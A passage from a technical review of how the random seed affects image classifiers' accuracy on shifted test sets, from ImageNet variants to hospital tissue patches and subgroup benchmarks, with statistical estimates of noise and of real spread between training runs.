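| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.29 | 1.16 |

All entries are in percentage points. The variance on sketches is 57 times as large as on the validation set, but the absolute differences are still modest, with two randomly chosen networks differing by about 0.3 points on sketches.

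Results on ImageNet-V2, a test set that imitates the original, show why subtracting noise matters. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with 100 seeds, using an improved 300-epoch recipe, and found a spread of 0.10 points on the validation set and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2. The smaller size of ImageNet-V2 can account for almost the whole increase. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so 0.10 points on the validation set's 50,000 images correspond to about 0.22 on ImageNet-V2's 10,000. Adding a real spread of 0.07 points, the size Jordan measured, gives √(0.22² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.23.

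The results for individual seeds in that experiment are consistent with this reading. The best seed on the validation set was not the best on ImageNet-V2, and a seed that did exceptionally well on ImageNet-V2 was only average on the validation set. The seed for Wightman and colleagues' reference network scored 0.13 points above the mean on the validation set but 0.09 points below the mean on ImageNet-V2.

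### Reconciling the two experiments

ObjectNet is the only clearly shifted test set that both experiments used, but their published figures are not directly comparable. The 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues report for ResNet-50 include sampling noise, which Jordan's 0.179 points for ResNet-18 exclude.

The p-value of the permutation test gives a rough estimate of how much of the observed variance was real. If 50 runs are equally good, their observed variance exceeds the noise variance by 68% or more only about once in 500 experiments, which corresponds to p = 0.002. The observed variance was therefore about 1.68 times the noise variance, and roughly 40% of it was real. This gives a distribution-wise spread of 0.2 × √0.4 ≈ 0.13 points, or between 0.1 and 0.16 allowing for rounding in the published figure. Fifty runs are too few for a more precise estimate. The result is a little below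 Jordan's but of the same order, which is reasonable agreement for two different networks.

The spread between seeds is one or two tenths of a point on renditions and ObjectNet photographs and slightly more on sketches, but it can be one or two points on a single severe corruption. One plausible reason is that a corruption changes every photograph in the same way, so a run that handles pixelation badly does so throughout the test set. ObjectNet photographs are unusual in many different ways, so a run's strengths and weaknesses can offset each other.

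The experiments cannot settle this, because D'Amour and colleagues did not test renditions and Jordan did not test corruptions. Differences between the two training recipes may also contribute. Contrast and pixelation rank in opposite order for ResNet-50 and BiT, so ResNet-18 may not react to pixelation as ResNet-50 does.

### What an average over corruptions hides

Most papers summarise ImageNet-C in a single number, the mean over all corruptions and levels. If runs that do well on one corruption do no better than others on the next, the differences largely cancel. For m corruptions with uncorrelated spreads s₁ to sₘ, the spread of the mean is

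(1/m) √(s₁² + … + sₘ²).

For the four corruptions that D'Amour and colleagues report for ResNet-50, this is

¼ √(2.4² + 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.66 points.

The mean accuracy of 24.9% seems fairly stable between seeds, but accuracy on pixelated photographs is not. Averaging over all 15 corruptions shrinks a difference that appears on only one of them. A run that scores 5 points above average on pixelation and average on the other 14 gains only a third of a point in the overall mean. The mean is therefore a poor summary for anyone whose images are pixelated but never show snow.

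How much the mean hides depends on the correlations. If all m corruptions have the same spread s and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the spread of the mean is

s √((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m).

If accuracy on each of 15 corruptions has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the average over all 15 has a standard deviation of 0.26s when the scores are uncorrelated, but 0.50s when every pair has a correlation of 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues found weak correlations between corruptions, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. But they could easily have missed correlations of 0.2, because a sample correlation has to exceed about 0.28 with 50 runs, or about 0.36 with 30, before its interval excludes zero.

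Averaging over corruptions does not always remove the variation between seeds. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), eight ResNet-18 seeds trained with a method designed to counter corruptions have mean ImageNet-C accuracies from 34.2% to 37.6%, although their accuracies on ordinary photographs are all between 68.2% and 68.5%. Even if the means were close, the runs could still differ on individual corruptions, so the score for each corruption is needed in either case.

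### Whether one score predicts another

Across seeds, D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy on the validation set and accuracy on corrupted images, again with confidence intervals that included zero. These results give little reason to expect that, among several networks trained with different seeds, the one most accurate on ordinary photographs will also be the most robust to corruptions.

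For ObjectNet, the reported figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the runs on the two tests. The correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71). The BiT result is the clearest sign of a useful relation in the experiment, but it has an alternative explanation. If one of the three ways of drawing the starting values gives better networks on both tests, the correlation would appear even if there were none among seeds within each group.

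Jordan's 1,000 runs give much more precise estimates. R² is the share of the variation in one test set's scores that a straight-line relation with another's accounts for. Of the ten pairs of test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch had the strongest relation, with R² = 0.14. R² was below 0.01 for the other nine pairs. Three of those weak relations were statistically significant: ImageNet-R with the validation set, ImageNet-Sketch with the validation set, and ObjectNet with ImageNet-V2. With so many runs, even a relation too weak to be useful can be statistically significant. R² between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet was 0.001, which is consistent with no relation.

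Jordan attributes the one stronger relation to the many sketch-like images in ImageNet-R, so it is evidence about sketches more than about robustness in general. The effect is also small. An R² of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, so the run with the highest ImageNet-R accuracy out of 50 would on average beat the mean on ImageNet-Sketch by about a quarter of a point. The run with the highest validation accuracy would beat it by less than a tenth of a point.

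The correlation is weak partly because the validation scores are noisy. Their observed spread was 0.118 points, but the distribution-wise spread was only 0.034, so real differences between networks make up about (0.034/0.118)² ≈ 8% of the variance. Even if the truly better networks were always better on sketches, R² between validation accuracy and sketch accuracy could hardly exceed 0.08. The observed value below 0.01 is therefore compatible with a modest relation between true held-out accuracy and sketch accuracy, but scores from 50,000 photographs are too noisy for anyone to exploit it.

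This problem affects the results on the shifted sets less, because real differences between runs make up more of their variance, so their near-independence is more informative. A run that is unusually good at sketches has no noticeable advantage on household objects, so the evidence does not support the idea that some seeds produce networks that are robust to every kind of shift.

### ImageNet-A and the networks that selected it

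ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its images were selected using the mistakes of particular networks. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wanted unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes, downloaded candidate images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and filtered these images with two fixed ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

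The team ran both networks on ten crops of each image and excluded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and finally picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads became 8,925 after the network filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions and 80 after the manual selection. The finished test set has 7,500 images. The team estimates that its graduate students label about 90% of them correctly.

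The two filtering networks score close to zero by construction, so their results don't measure how hard the images are for other networks. A ResNet-50 with a new seed is a fairer test. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one from scratch, and it correctly classified 2.17% of the 7,500 images, or about 163. On ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, typical networks reach 90% accuracy or more.

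The low score shows how much the ten crops and the confidence limit matter. Suppose the test set were simply every ImageNet validation image that one ResNet-50 got wrong, about 24.1% of the total. Two runs in the experiment of D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16.0% of images. Since the runs are equally good, the second can be right where the first is wrong on at most about half of these, or 8% of all images. The second run could then score up to 8/24.1, or 33%, on a test set where the first scores zero, and the gap would be an artefact of the selection. The ten crops and the confidence limit removed most of this artefact by excluding near misses, which a new seed might have classified correctly.

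Some of the selection effect remains for the ResNet-50 architecture in general. AlexNet, a much older network with far lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, scores 1.77% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as the new ResNet-50. The filter removed the images that ResNet-50s recognise most easily, regardless of whether AlexNet got them right. Changing the training recipe can also more than double the score. The same ResNet-50 architecture reached 7.3% with CutMix, an augmentation method that pastes part of one training image into another.

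Hendrycks and colleagues report only one newly trained baseline, so their results can't be used to estimate how much the score varies between seeds. The baseline gets 98% of the images wrong, and at that accuracy sampling noise would contribute at most 0.17 points. Even a small spread between seeds would be weak evidence of stability, because the score has little room to fall.

### Vision transformers, CLIP and self-supervised models

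Since the two central experiments, researchers have increasingly used vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how to combine information from them. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy varies between seeds about as much as that of convolutional networks. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet to compare ways of cropping the training images, with three seeds per setting. Pooled over 30 of these settings, the spread between seeds is about 0.14 points. It falls from about 0.20 points after 30 epochs to 0.11 after 300, consistent with the CIFAR-10 finding that longer training makes runs more alike. Chou tested the networks only on the validation set, with two sets of labels, and not on corruptions, renditions or ObjectNet.

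The closest figures for shifted test sets come from *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022), which fine-tunes transformers to rely more on the object and less on the background. For the large transformer, the spread in top-5 accuracy across three seeds was 0.6 points on ImageNet-A, 0.3 on ImageNet-R, 0.1 on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.3 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.2 on ObjectNet. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores. Each seed also selected different classes for fine-tuning, so the training images varied too. With only three seeds, the standard error of each spread is about half its value. The figures suggest that fine-tuned transformers, like ResNets, vary by tenths of a point on natural shifts, but they cannot show which of the two varies more.

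In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers on only 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, with three seeds for each training method. One group started from random weights. Another started from a self-supervised model, which had learned from unlabeled images by filling in hidden parts. A third started from random weights but learned to imitate which parts of an image the self-supervised model combined.

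The ImageNet experiments used fixed training lengths, but Ponnock's experiment stopped each run once validation accuracy had not improved for 25 epochs. Runs of the imitation method that differed only in their seed stopped anywhere from epoch 145 to epoch 290, and their held-out accuracies spanned 5.6 points. Ponnock measured robustness as shifted accuracy divided by held-out accuracy. Across 15 runs of the imitation method and its variants, the correlation between this ratio and the stopping epoch was 0.978. The seed thus affected robustness largely by changing how long the network trained. A spread measured under such a rule would exceed the spread between fully trained networks, and it is not directly comparable with Jordan's figures.

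CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions, and can then classify images by comparing them with written class names, without training on the test's classes. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of image and text networks from scratch. They repeated one important comparison, between a smaller and a larger text network, with three seeds. The smaller one did better on average over 30 tasks (p = 0.04). Those tasks include five shifted versions of ImageNet, but the average can hide variation on any one of them, as can the mean over ImageNet-C.

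No experiment with many seeds seems to cover vision transformers trained from scratch on the full ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet. The same is true of CLIP models pretrained with different seeds. For self-supervised models, Picard varied the fine-tuning seed and tested only ordinary photographs, and Ponnock used a single pretrained model. The effect of the pretraining seed on these models' accuracy on shifted images remains unknown.

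## Retraining experiments on medical images and rare subgroups

Accuracy varies more between seeds on Camelyon17-WILDS, where the test images come from a new hospital, than on any of the shifted ImageNet sets. The standard deviation across ten runs of the same training recipe was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for ResNet-50 on heavily pixelated photographs. The cause is harder to establish because the test patches come from only ten microscope slides.

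### Ten runs on tissue from a new hospital

Classifiers for this dataset learn to detect tumour in patches of lymph node tissue from three hospitals. Researchers choose settings using patches from a fourth hospital and test on patches from a fifth, which serve as the shifted data. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from scratch with ten seeds. They compared ordinary training with three methods meant to make a network depend less on which hospital an image comes from. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in parentheses.

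| Test patches | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 93.2 (5.2) | 95.4 (3.6) | 91.6 (7.7) | 93.7 (5.2) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) | 85.5 (2.2) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) | 68.4 (7.3) |

Unlike on ImageNet, the runs also differ widely on held-out patches, with a spread of 5.2 points. Their mean accuracy is 93.2% and no run can exceed 100%, so a spread that wide implies that at least one run did much worse than the rest. For example, nine runs near 95% and one near 78% would produce about the same mean and spread. The 6.4-point spread at the new hospital is therefore not enough to show that runs with equal held-out accuracy differ there.

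The smaller spread on the fourth hospital is partly a result of the stopping rule. Koh and colleagues trained each network for at most five epochs and kept the version that scored highest on the fourth hospital. This tends to even out the scores on that hospital, but has no comparable effect on the held-out patches or the fifth hospital.

To check whether the fifth hospital's patches are hard to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides, which held about 6% of the test patches, into the training set. Mean accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of those patches are not too hard for the network. The spread also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points, but with ten runs this increase could be due to chance.

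Because of this variation, Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits a method to the public Camelyon17-WILDS leaderboard to train it with ten seeds, while three are enough for the other WILDS datasets. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds, the standard error of the mean is 3.7 points for three runs and 2.0 points for ten.

Even ten runs per method are too few to resolve small differences. Ordinary training beats Group DRO by 1.9 points on the fifth hospital, but the standard error of that difference is 3.1 points. Its 10.8-point lead over CORAL, with a standard error of 3.2 points, is much more certain. Reducing either standard error to one point would take about 100 training runs per method.

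### Architecture, stopping time and stain colour

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an even larger range of accuracies among 461 classifiers trained on Camelyon17-WILDS with many architectures and seeds. For classifiers with about 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy on the fifth hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. On most of the paper's other datasets, held-out accuracy closely predicted accuracy on shifted data.

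The classifiers in this 45-point range differ in architecture as well as seed. To separate the two effects, Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged its accuracies, which divides the variance due to seeds by ten. R² between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the fifth hospital was 0.40 for single runs and 0.39 for the averages. It should have been much higher for the averages if seeds had caused most of the scatter. Most of the scatter in this collection must therefore come from the architectures, though seeds may still move a given architecture's accuracy by several points.

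The training recipe affects how predictable a model's accuracy is at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues computed R² for several recipes after transforming the accuracies to make their relationship more linear.

| Recipe | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped at the best score on the fourth hospital | – | 0.46 |
| Stopped at the best held-out score | – | 0.77 |
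| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Pretraining on ImageNet did not help. Miller and colleagues also trained with random colour changes, chosen to imitate the visual differences between hospitals. These changes raised average accuracy on the fifth hospital and greatly reduced the scatter. The remaining scatter was largely due to seeds, since averaging ten runs raised R² from 0.77 to 0.95. Because all of these networks had fairly high held-out accuracy, the close relation may not extend to weaker ones.

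The colour result suggests that the networks differ in how they use stain colour. A network trained on images from three hospitals can learn to use their stain colours in ways that fail at a fourth or fifth hospital. Varying the colours at random during training makes colour a less reliable cue, so the networks are less likely to learn to use it.

### How much evidence ten slides provide

Miller and colleagues suggest that the scatter may also arise because patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, which makes the test set's effective size smaller than its 85,054 patches.

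A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the patches were independent, sampling noise at 70.3% accuracy would be at most

√(0.703 × 0.297 / 85,054) ≈ 0.0016,

or 0.16 points, which is negligible next to 6.4. But suppose the patches were worth only n independent images. Noise alone could then account for the whole spread if

n = (0.703 × 0.297) / 0.064² ≈ 51.

That would be about five independent images per slide. The true number could be that low if a network tends to get most of a slide's images right or most of them wrong.

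Miller and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, using photographs of aeroplanes and cats rather than tissue. They built test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller set of photographs. Held-out accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very poorly with only one or two original photographs per class but well with 100 or 500, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, since R² was still 0.89 when the training images came from two originals per class.

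The simulation shows that similar test images can produce this kind of scatter, but not that they do so on Camelyon17-WILDS. Ten slides with thousands of varied patches fall somewhere between two photographs and 200. The fourth hospital also supplied ten slides, and the spread on them was only half as large, but the stopping rule makes that comparison unreliable.

If a run does badly because one slide contains unusual tissue, its disadvantage would shrink as the fifth hospital supplied more slides. If it misreads that hospital's stain, the disadvantage would persist however many slides the hospital supplied, but might disappear at a sixth hospital. The benefit of colour changes suggests that stain is an important part of the explanation. If so, some seeds do produce better classifiers for this hospital than others, but a test at one hospital is weak evidence of which would do better at hospitals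 in general.

Anyone with the predictions of the ten runs could check part of this by applying Jordan's variance formula with slides instead of patches as the independent units, because the dataset records which slide each patch comes from. Ten slides would give only a rough estimate. A stronger test would evaluate the same runs on images from several new hospitals.

By contrast, accuracy varied little between runs on RxRx1-WILDS, another WILDS dataset. Its models identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received from microscope images, and the shifted test images come from 14 laboratory batches that were absent from training. Over three runs, Koh and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 35.9% on familiar batches and 29.9% on new ones, with a spread of 0.4 points in both cases. A run that is less accurate on one batch may be more accurate on another, so these differences can average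 out. But the training also differed, with networks starting from ImageNet weights and training for 90 epochs, so the number of batches may not be the main reason for the stability.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a decision. Retraining it alone helps to show where in the network the differences between seeds arise. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) retrained only the last layer of one of the ten DenseNets from the WILDS experiment, using six seeds. Accuracy on the fifth hospital was 68.4%, with a spread of only 0.1 points. Similarly, training Jordan's linear classifier on CIFAR-10 always ended at the same solution.

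In a second experiment, reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of each of the ten DenseNets with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. The retraining seed again made little difference, but the seed used to train the original network made a large one. The retrained classifiers had similar held-out accuracy, so a few failed runs cannot fully explain the variation at the fifth hospital. The seed apparently matters mainly because it affects the features that the earlier layers learn.

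For nearly all of the ten networks, retraining for more epochs raised held-out accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on data from the fifth hospital. A researcher who pooled all ten networks after a fixed number of epochs would miss this relation because differences between the original seeds would hide it.

Ordinary retraining finds nearly the same last layer every time, but other last layers with very different accuracy at the new hospital exist. To find them, the second experiment trained 24 classifiers together on the same frozen features and minimised

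classification loss + λ × similarity between classifiers,

with λ = 10. The similarity term compares how each classifier's output responds to small changes in the features. It is large when two classifiers respond to the same changes, so minimising the sum pushes them to rely on different features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies at both the training hospitals and the fifth hospital. Up to a point, classifiers with better held-out accuracy also did better at the fifth hospital. Beyond it, further gains on held-out patches came with losses there.

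*Predicting is not Understanding* used a similar constraint and added a second that restricts the classifiers to kinds of variation found in real images. With both constraints, the best of 12 classifiers averaged 81.6% on the fifth hospital, 13 points above ordinary retraining on the same features. The frozen network evidently contained the features needed for better performance, but its usual last layer did not use them well.

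A small spread between seeds does not mean that the training data determine how the classifier behaves elsewhere. The last layer is almost identical across seeds, yet many alternatives to it behave differently at the new hospital. A user also could not expect 81.6% accuracy without further information, because the experiment used labelled patches from the fifth hospital to pick the best classifier.

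However, a small number of such labels may be enough. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of that hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, the classifiers' accuracy on them correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the full test set. A hospital choosing among several runs would therefore probably learn more from labelling a few hundred of its own patches than from comparing held-out scores. Patches from the same slides resemble each other, so the correlation would probably be lower for slides that contributed no labels.

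### Retinal photographs and skin conditions

The team that trained the 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet also studied two classifiers designed for clinical use. Both were Inception-V4 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The team fine-tuned each one ten times, changing only the random starting values.

The first classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. Its training photographs came from the United States and India, and the shifted test used a type of camera not used in training. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the 287 photographs from the new camera type than on the 3,712 in the standard test set. A test of the difference between the two standard deviations gave z = 2.47 (p = 0.007).

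The result is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The test accounts for the imprecision of each standard deviation, but not for the larger standard deviation expected with a smaller test set. If all ten runs were equally good and the photographs equally hard, sampling noise alone would make the standard deviation √(3,712/287) ≈ 3.6 times as large on the new camera. It is fairer to compare the new camera with each familiar camera type separately, since each type has fewer photographs than the whole test set. AUC also varied more on the new camera than on most of these types.

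The team also plotted calibration curves for two of the ten runs. These curves compare the probabilities a network assigns with the actual frequency of disease. The two runs' curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new camera.

Such a difference could matter even if the two runs had the same AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A clinic that refers every patient scored above a fixed probability might refer many more people with one run than with the other. But ten runs form 45 pairs, so curves for one pair cannot show how common such disagreement is.

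The second classifier identifies skin conditions from photographs. The team divided the test set by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale of how skin reacts to sunlight that runs from type I, which burns most easily, to type VI. The p-values come from the comparison with random groups of the same size.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
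| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Accuracy varied noticeably between runs for both type II and type IV, but it often varied just as much for random groups the same size as type II. Type IV is the only type for which accuracy seemed to vary more than in random groups of the same size, and the evidence for this is weak.

Seed effects may still exist in the other groups despite their high p-values. For type V in particular, the test has little chance of detecting them. If accuracy were 70%, sampling noise on 109 images could have a standard deviation as large as 4.4 points. A real spread of 2 points would then raise the total only from 4.4 to 4.8, which is hard to detect because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. An experiment of this size is therefore least informative about the groups with the fewest test images.

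Small groups also make fairness comparisons unstable. Suppose that ten runs all had a true accuracy of 70% on both type II and type IV. The measured gap between the two groups could still vary with a standard deviation of up to

√(0.21/437 + 0.21/798) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points. The largest and smallest gaps among the ten runs would then differ by about 8 points. On this test set some runs would appear to treat the two skin types more equally than others, even though there was no real difference between them.

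### Why worst-group accuracy varies so much

Worst-group accuracy is a run's lowest accuracy on any group. It can vary more between runs than ordinary accuracy even when the runs are equally good, partly because groups can be small. If every run has a true accuracy of 70% on a group of 100 images, the standard deviation from sampling noise can reach √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points, and the best and worst of ten runs could differ by about 14 points. For a group of 10,000 images, these figures fall to 0.46 and 1.4 points.

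The second reason is that the minimum of several group accuracies varies more than their average. For four such groups with independent errors and a true accuracy of 70% each, the average accuracy has a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. The minimum has a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points, because it depends on whichever group happened to score lowest. The minimum is also biased downward, averaging about 65% even though every group's true accuracy is 70%.

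The bias largely disappears if one group is much harder than the rest, because the minimum is then nearly always that group's accuracy. But the score also has all of that group's noise. If the group has 100 images and a true accuracy of 60%, for example, the noise can reach 4.9 points, however large the other groups are.

The test groups in Waterbirds are larger than this. The two smallest have 642 images each, and at 65% accuracy the sampling noise in either is at most 1.9 points. A reported spread of one or two points may therefore not reflect a real difference between the runs.

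### Waterbirds, MetaShift and other subgroup benchmarks

Recent papers usually report standard deviations for worst-group accuracy, but often from very few runs. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, trained ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet three times on each of three benchmarks. With ordinary training, they obtained these figures, with standard deviations in parentheses:

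| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 (0.5) | 91.6 (0.1) |
| MetaShift | 61.3 (3.4) | 73.9 (1.5) |
| NICO++ | 74.9 (1.8) | 90.9 (0.3) |

On all three, worst-group accuracy varied at least twice as much as average accuracy. Smaller groups would produce this pattern without any seed effect, and three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

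The spread is large enough to affect the ranking of methods. On NICO++, Yadav and colleagues' new method had a worst-group accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 87.3% for the best earlier method. Their spreads were 3.8 and 3.9 points over three runs each, so these results give no reason to prefer either method. The 12.5-point gain over ordinary training is far easier to distinguish from chance.

Results can differ more between papers than within any one paper. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, while Yadav and colleagues reported 70.8%. Differences in when training stops may contribute to this gap. In their study of inverse correlations, Teney and colleagues trained several methods on Waterbirds with ten seeds and recorded accuracy after every epoch. Both held-out and shifted accuracy varied widely, and the epoch with the best held-out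 accuracy was generally not the one with the best shifted accuracy. Two research teams with different stopping rules can therefore report different results for nominally the same baseline.

In the standard Waterbirds training set, 5% of the birds appear on the unusual background for their class, so the background doesn't always match the label. In a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. The training labels are therefore the same whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds, and the labels alone don't determine which task the network is meant to learn.

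*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. It also uses four versions of MetaShift, in which some test groups are absent from the training data and the distance d measures the size of the shift. The table gives the paper's results for ordinary training.

| Training set | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
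|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% on the usual background | 64.9 | 1.5 |
| Waterbirds, 100% on the usual background | 46.4 | 6.9 |
| MetaShift, d = 0.44 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| MetaShift, d = 0.71 | 75.8 | 0.8 |
| MetaShift, d = 1.12 | 61.9 | 5.9 |
| MetaShift, d = 1.43 | 52.6 | 2.6 |

On Waterbirds, removing the counterexamples lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.5 points and raised the spread from 1.5 to 6.9 points. Sampling noise could explain all of the 1.5-point spread, but not the 6.9-point one. If the test groups are the same size in both versions, the noise is at most 2.0 points, which leaves a real spread of at least √(6.9² − 2.0²) ≈ 6.6 points.

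The other methods in the same comparison do not confirm that missing counterexamples caused the increase for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues tested eleven methods on both versions. From the 95% to the 100% version, the spread rose for six of them and fell for five. Two of the falls were steep, from 7.1 to 2.2 points and from 5.9 to 0.9. The median spread was 2.3 points in both versions. If each figure came from three runs, as is common in this literature, an increase as large as the one for ordinary training would occur by chance about once in 22 comparisons.

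The results are similar on Spawrious, a collection of dog images with misleading backgrounds. Across its six versions, ordinary training had spreads between 1.0 and 3.7 points. The smallest spread was on the version with the lowest worst-group accuracy, 50.7%. Missing counterexamples reliably lower worst-group accuracy, but it is unclear whether they also make it vary more between seeds. The spread can stay small if every run learns to rely on the background, because all the runs then fail in the same way.

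The differences between methods help show how much these spreads matter. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of 22 methods on several benchmarks. The standard deviation across methods was 13.9 points on CelebA (celebrity portraits), 5.3 on Waterbirds and 3.0 on MetaShift. The MetaShift figure is about the same size as the 3.4 points that Yadav and colleagues found between seeds of ordinary training, although the two papers may not use the same version of the dataset. When methods differ this little, changing the seed could move a method past many of its competitors.

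## Why runs that agree on familiar images disagree on shifted ones

A new seed changes accuracy on shifted images only if training amplifies a small random difference into a substantially different network, and that difference affects many shifted images in the same way. If the effects varied from image to image, gains on some would cancel losses on others. Experiments have firmly established that training amplifies small differences. The explanation for why many images share the same errors rests on proofs about simple models and less direct evidence from real networks.

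### How training amplifies a tiny change

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that matters. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, then repeated the training exactly, except that they moved one starting weight to the next number the computer can represent, a change of less than a billionth. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.1%.

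Across 100 training runs that each began with a different one-bit change, two networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images on average, compared with 10.7% when all the usual randomness was switched on. The same tiny change did not alter any of the test predictions of linear classifiers, but adding a single hidden layer between the pixels and the output was enough to make accuracy vary between runs.

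Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one random starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for a network with an entirely new seed. After short training, the altered networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images and those with new seeds on about 8.5%, so the small change takes time to have its full effect.

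Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when training is most sensitive. They copied a network partway through training, nudged the copy's weights once, and trained both on identical images in identical order. To compare the finished networks, with weights θ and θ′, they computed the loss barrier, which is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

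for α between 0 and 1, where L is the training loss. The barrier measures how far the loss rises along the straight path from one network to the other. If it is near zero, the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss.

Slightly changing a single weight at the start of training reliably led to a high barrier. Small changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, but this did not lower the barrier. The networks therefore probably compute different functions, rather than being the same network with its neurons in a different order.

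Summers and Dinneen found a much longer sensitive period. When they kept networks identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the randomness differ, final accuracy still varied almost as much as usual. The two findings are compatible because these networks received new random differences at every later step, not just one small change. Networks with a barrier of zero between them can also label individual images differently.

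Both teams, like Jordan in the replication, measured amplification on familiar images. Amplification explains why runs disagree on those images, but not why their accuracies diverge on shifted ones. On held-out photographs, the errors are nearly independent and the disagreements mostly cancel out.

### Which source of randomness matters most

Summers and Dinneen also varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each.

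| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the table gives little reason to rank the sources. The rounding differences come from cuDNN, a library of fast routines for graphics processors that does not always return the same result. Fixing the seed does not remove these differences, so two runs with the same seed can still produce different networks. Switching to exactly repeatable routines slowed training by about 15%.

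In Jordan's replication, which used 4,000 runs per setting, the effect of combining sources of randomness depended on training length. After 64 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when every source varied. After four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. The sources therefore add to one another in short training, but in long training any one of them produces nearly the full spread.

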